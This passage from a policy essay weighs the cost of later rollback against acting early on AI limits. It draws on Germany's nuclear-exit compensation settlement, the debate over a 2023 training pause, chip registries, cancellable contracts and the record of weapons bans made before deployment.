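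E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit but found that the state owed compensation for two things. One was production granted in 2002 that the owners could no longer use. The other was money they had invested because they relied on the 2010 extension. The court awarded nothing for the extra production granted in 2010, which the owners had not earned through any investment of their own. The government's first attempt at a compensation law also failed in court, and the parties settled in March 2021:

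| Company | Compensation (millions of euros) | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | Unusable production |
| RWE | 880 | Unusable production |
| EnBW | 80 | Wasted investment |
| E.ON | 42.5 | Wasted investment |
| Total | 2,427.5 | |

The settlement valued unusable production at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, so the payment to Vattenfall corresponds to about 43 million megawatt-hours, or roughly 30% of what all German reactors generated in 2010. Press reports had put the companies' claims as high as €19 billion. The state paid about an eighth of that, after a dispute that lasted ten years.

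The compensation was only part of the cost of rollback. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that replacing nuclear power, largely with coal, cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution. Even the low figure exceeds the entire settlement. The exit has also been hard to undo. Some politicians wanted to restart reactors after the last three closed in April 2023, but the owners were already dismantling them.

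The bill was fairly small because the 2002 law had set how much the owners could expect to produce, and they had already produced most of it. AI companies have no such allowance. A government that wanted to keep a later limit affordable could create a similar allowance by issuing data-centre permits that expire or explicitly allow for new limits on training. It should also avoid encouraging investment that it may soon want to stop. Germany encouraged such investment for a few months in 2010 and 2011.

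American owners might get less compensation than German ones. US courts rarely order compensation when a regulation leaves a property with some profitable use, and a data centre that could no longer train large models could still serve customers. Congress might compensate owners anyway to get enough votes for the restriction.

### The case for acting later

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei thinks this "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models provide plenty of useful evidence,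 so an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the danger.

In the two-period example, Amodei is saying that a pause in 2023 would have lost B and taught almost nothing. The company he runs grew enormously in the years when he thinks it was right not to pause, but his argument does not depend on his motives. It is persuasive about research on how models behave, but weaker about everything else a pause might have achieved, since engineers can design chip monitors and diplomats can agree on inspection procedures without a dangerous model to study.

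An early rule may also ban the wrong thing, even if it looks sensible at the time. A 2023 cap on training compute at the level of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 while forbidding larger models that were less capable. R1, released in January 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but was much better at mathematics, because developers had learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Lawmakers could have amended the cap, but by then companies would have built their businesses around the old definition.

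Molecular biologists handled similar ignorance fairly well in the 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists resumed most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments expected to be more dangerous. US authorities relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The pause was easy because there was no industry yet and a few public agencies funded most of the laboratories, whereas AI now has an industry and does not get most of its funding from a few public agencies.

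### Buying the option without stopping deployment

Holding a technology back is only one way to keep a later limit possible. A government can also let companies deploy it while paying for measures that would make rollback easier. Return to the case where rollback costs 30 and the parties can verify it 70% of the time, so that deploying first has an expected loss of 16.2. Suppose a chip registry costs 1 and raises the verification rate to 95%:

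1. The expected loss from harm falls to 0.2 × (0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 200), or 7.7.
2. Adding the cost of the registry brings the total to 8.7.
3. That is less than the 10 lost by holding back, so the government should deploy and keep the registry.

The figures are invented, but they show why a modest measure can be worth more than it costs even if nobody signs a limitation agreement. This point also weakens Amodei's objection to acting early, because a registry set up in 2023 would have been useful without any research on that year's models. It would now cover most chips, because the stock has grown so quickly since then.

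Contracts that are easy to cancel could also preserve options. KSL reports that Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, can largely be cancelled with 90 days' notice. At least one large supplier has therefore accepted the risk of cancellation. Governments could encourage clauses that suspend payment if a treaty forbids the planned use, although suppliers would probably charge more for contracts that include them.

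Companies have reasons to resist even these measures. A registry reveals something about their plans, and they may suspect that the government will follow it with controls they would otherwise have avoided. That suspicion is reasonable, since the registry is meant to make controls possible. A registry would also not address open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or dangers that do not depend on large numbers of chips.

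### How bans before deployment have fared

If early restraint were reliably easier, bans on weapons that nobody had yet deployed should have a good record. The record is mixed:

| Agreement | What it banned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas | Both sides fired gas shells in the First World War |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica | Still observed |
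| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | No known breach, though the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor | No known breach |

The 1899 declaration shows how an early definition can be too narrow. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium, which did not break the letter of the declaration because it covered only projectiles. The Soviet Union later found a similar gap in the Outer Space Treaty. It deployed a missile that could put a warhead into orbit but would bring it down before it completed a full circuit. The American government decided that this was not a violation.

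As with blinding lasers, governments had little use for what they gave up in the treaties that lasted. For example, a missile on the seabed would have been easier to find than one on a submarine, and the Seabed Treaty did not restrict submarines. Because governments choose which bans to sign, it is unclear from this list whether the bans lasted because they came early or whether states only agree early to ban things they don't want.

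Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth looked at a much longer list of arms control successes and failures in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They attribute the outcomes to how desirable and how feasible restraint was. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible people find it. Feasibility depends partly on whether the rule is clear, whether states can verify compliance and how many states must take part. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but narrower agreements may work.

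Before deployment, fewer states may need to agree on a rule, but a clear rule is also harder to write. An early ban on one use of AI is more likely to last if states have another way to do the same job, as they had with submarines. Very large training runs do not yet have an obvious substitute, so an early cap on them would come under pressure as soon as one side thought a bigger model would give it a decisive advantage.
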